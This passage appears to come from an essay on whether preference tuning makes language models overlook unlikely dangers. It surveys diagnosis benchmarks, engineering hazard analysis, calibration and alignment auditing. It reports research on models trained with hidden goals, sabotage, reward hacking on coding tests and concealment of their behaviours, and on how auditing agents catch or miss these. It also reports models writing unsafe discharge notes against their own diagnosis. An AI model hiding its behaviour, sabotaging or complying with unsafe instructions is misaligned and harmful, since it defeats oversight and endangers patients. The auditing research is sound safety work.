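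Older software avoids this problem by comparing a patient's abnormalities with a stored profile of each disease, so it still considers diseases that few people write about. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy...* found that language models diagnose less accurately than these tools. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) identified 223 patients whose hospital notes mentioned rare diseases, out of 1,000 sampled, and open language models performed poorly at proposing the right diseases for them.

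Engineers have long used checklists for a similar reason. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant part by part and asks what would happen if the flow, pressure or temperature were too high or too low. When the team gets to "too much heat in the reactor", it discusses runaway reactions, however improbable anyone thinks they are. In another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers look for unsafe control actions, such as starting the cooling too late.

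Researchers now use language models in this work, as in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026). A fixed procedure should make a model's narrow default answers less harmful, because the procedure supplies the awkward questions. The model could still overlook a hazard when answering one of them. Researchers could test the effect of preference tuning by asking a base model and its tuned version to list the hazards of the same plant, then comparing both lists with an expert team's.

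### Dangers a model considers too unlikely

One of the Microsoft cases concerned a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, OpenAI's o3 focused too narrowly on antibiotic toxicity. It ordered a brain scan and other tests, at a total cost of $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. When o3 played MAI-DxO's five roles, it considered poisons available in the hospital in the first round and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and o3 reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

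Nori and colleagues suspect that post-training for general use gives models biases that the roles can override, but they did not test base models, so this is only a hypothesis. We also can't tell from the case whether o3 working alone never thought of hand sanitizer or thought of it and dismissed it. Either way, changing the instructions was enough to bring the idea up. Across the models they tested, the role system raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

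To measure credence directly, researchers would need to compare many low stated probabilities with how often the events happened. This approach is better developed in weather forecasting than for language models. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) found that leading statistical and machine learning models gave poorly calibrated forecasts of extreme wind speeds. Training the models on a different score improved those forecasts but made forecasts of ordinary winds less well calibrated.

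The reactor example shows how a crude correction could go wrong. Suppose developers want a model to warn about runaways, so they train it on past faults with the log score and count every runaway ten times. The credence that scores best rises from 2% to 17% for the runaway and falls from 70% to 59% for the sensor. The model would now warn about runaways, but its probabilities would be wrong for every cause. Wessel and colleagues used more careful methods and still had to trade one kind of accuracy for the other.

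Testing low credences also takes a lot of data. A record of 1,000 faults will contain about five runaways if the true rate is 0.5%, and about one if it is 0.1%. With the harm and cost assumed earlier, a warning only breaks even at the higher rate and is clearly not worth giving at the lower one. A benchmark with a few hundred questions could hardly distinguish a model that was right about such a danger from one that underestimated it fivefold.

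### Agents that search for hidden flaws

One unlikely but dangerous possibility for AI developers is that a new model has a harmful goal or habit that ordinary tests don't reveal. Some developers now use AI agents to look for these problems. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that investigates a model deliberately trained to have a hidden goal. The agent can question the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings.

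A single agent found the goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If runs failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 43% with four runs and 75% with ten. Unless Anthropic used only about four agents at a time, either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or some correct findings were lost when the results were combined.

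Anthropic built another agent to search broadly, by holding hundreds of conversations with a model and looking for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, but it also left a person with a large number of suspicious conversations to review.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring Russia's interests. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times and ended each run with ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%.

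Giving the agent suspicions from an earlier audit could make it less observant. In one condition, it could read summaries of an automated audit that had focused mainly on high-stakes sabotage. In runs where it used the summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as in ordinary runs, and in half of those runs it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. With access to the summaries, the agent identified a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 without them. It detected a habit of deferring to users more often with the summaries, in 41 runs compared with 17 without them.

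Agents also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only appeared to solve them. A tool for reading its internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more and more enthusiastic during conversations, and agents mistook this for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that verifying a hypothesis is easy compared with finding the right one among many possibilities.

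Audits can work well when the danger is obvious. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and accused neither of two harmless models. The test therefore checked for false alarms, but on only two models. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

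### Dangers noticed but not reported

Handler and colleagues provide the clearest medical example of a model noticing a danger without properly warning about it. They used 191 questions that physicians had written to lure models into unsafe answers. One included a description of a five-year-old with fever and the classic signs of appendicitis, followed by an instruction to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics.

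Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes without objecting to the plan, and sometimes named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis in the same reply. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 mentioned the risk but went along with the plan. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Across all 191 questions, the models gave inappropriate guidance in 59% to 91% of cases, and in 51% to 82% when told to be careful.

Low credence can't explain why a model would write a discharge note that names appendicitis. The models followed their instructions, much as the research agents described earlier answered despite noticing that evidence was missing. Preference tuning could contribute by rewarding compliance, but so could SFT on examples of obedient assistants.

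*AuditBench* provides more direct evidence that training can suppress a model's reports of a behavior without removing the behavior. The researchers gave models hidden behaviors, then trained the models not to admit to them. Some models imitated answers that contained no admission, while others were trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from individual answers labeled good or bad instead of from compared pairs. The KTO models admitted to their behaviors less often than the others, but still displayed them.

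The researchers intended to suppress these admissions, which ordinary preference tuning does not aim to do. But if judges consistently gave lower scores to warnings about runaway reactions, a model could learn through the same mechanism to leave out a danger that still influenced its reasoning.

The most successful tool in *AuditBench* removed the chat format. A helper model wrote the openings of many plain texts, and the model under investigation continued them as a base model would. This often revealed information that the model withheld as an assistant, especially when it had learned its behavior from written descriptions. The tool helped little with models trained on example conversations and then with KTO. A developer could look for suppressed warnings similarly by having a tuned model continue an incident report about an overheating reactor.

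### Before and after preference tuning

None of these tests of diagnosis, premature closure or auditing compares a base model with a version that differs only in ordinary preference tuning. The closest comparison, in *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization* (2025), starts from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which had already gone through post-training. The model read a short description of a patient and listed ten possible rare diseases. Its list originally included the correct disease only 5.19% of the time. Further training on preferences designed to teach biomedical knowledge raised that share.

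Preference tuning can therefore make a model better at proposing rare diseases when the preferences reward doing so, as the theory predicts. The result doesn't show what happens when judges compare everyday answers and have no particular interest in rare diseases.

To test warnings directly, researchers could give the checkpoints from before and after preference tuning the same cases, most of them harmless and a few dangerous. They could record whether each checkpoint raised the danger unprompted, what probability it gave when asked, and whether its final reply mentioned the danger. They would also have to count warnings in the harmless cases, because a checkpoint that warned about everything would never miss a danger.
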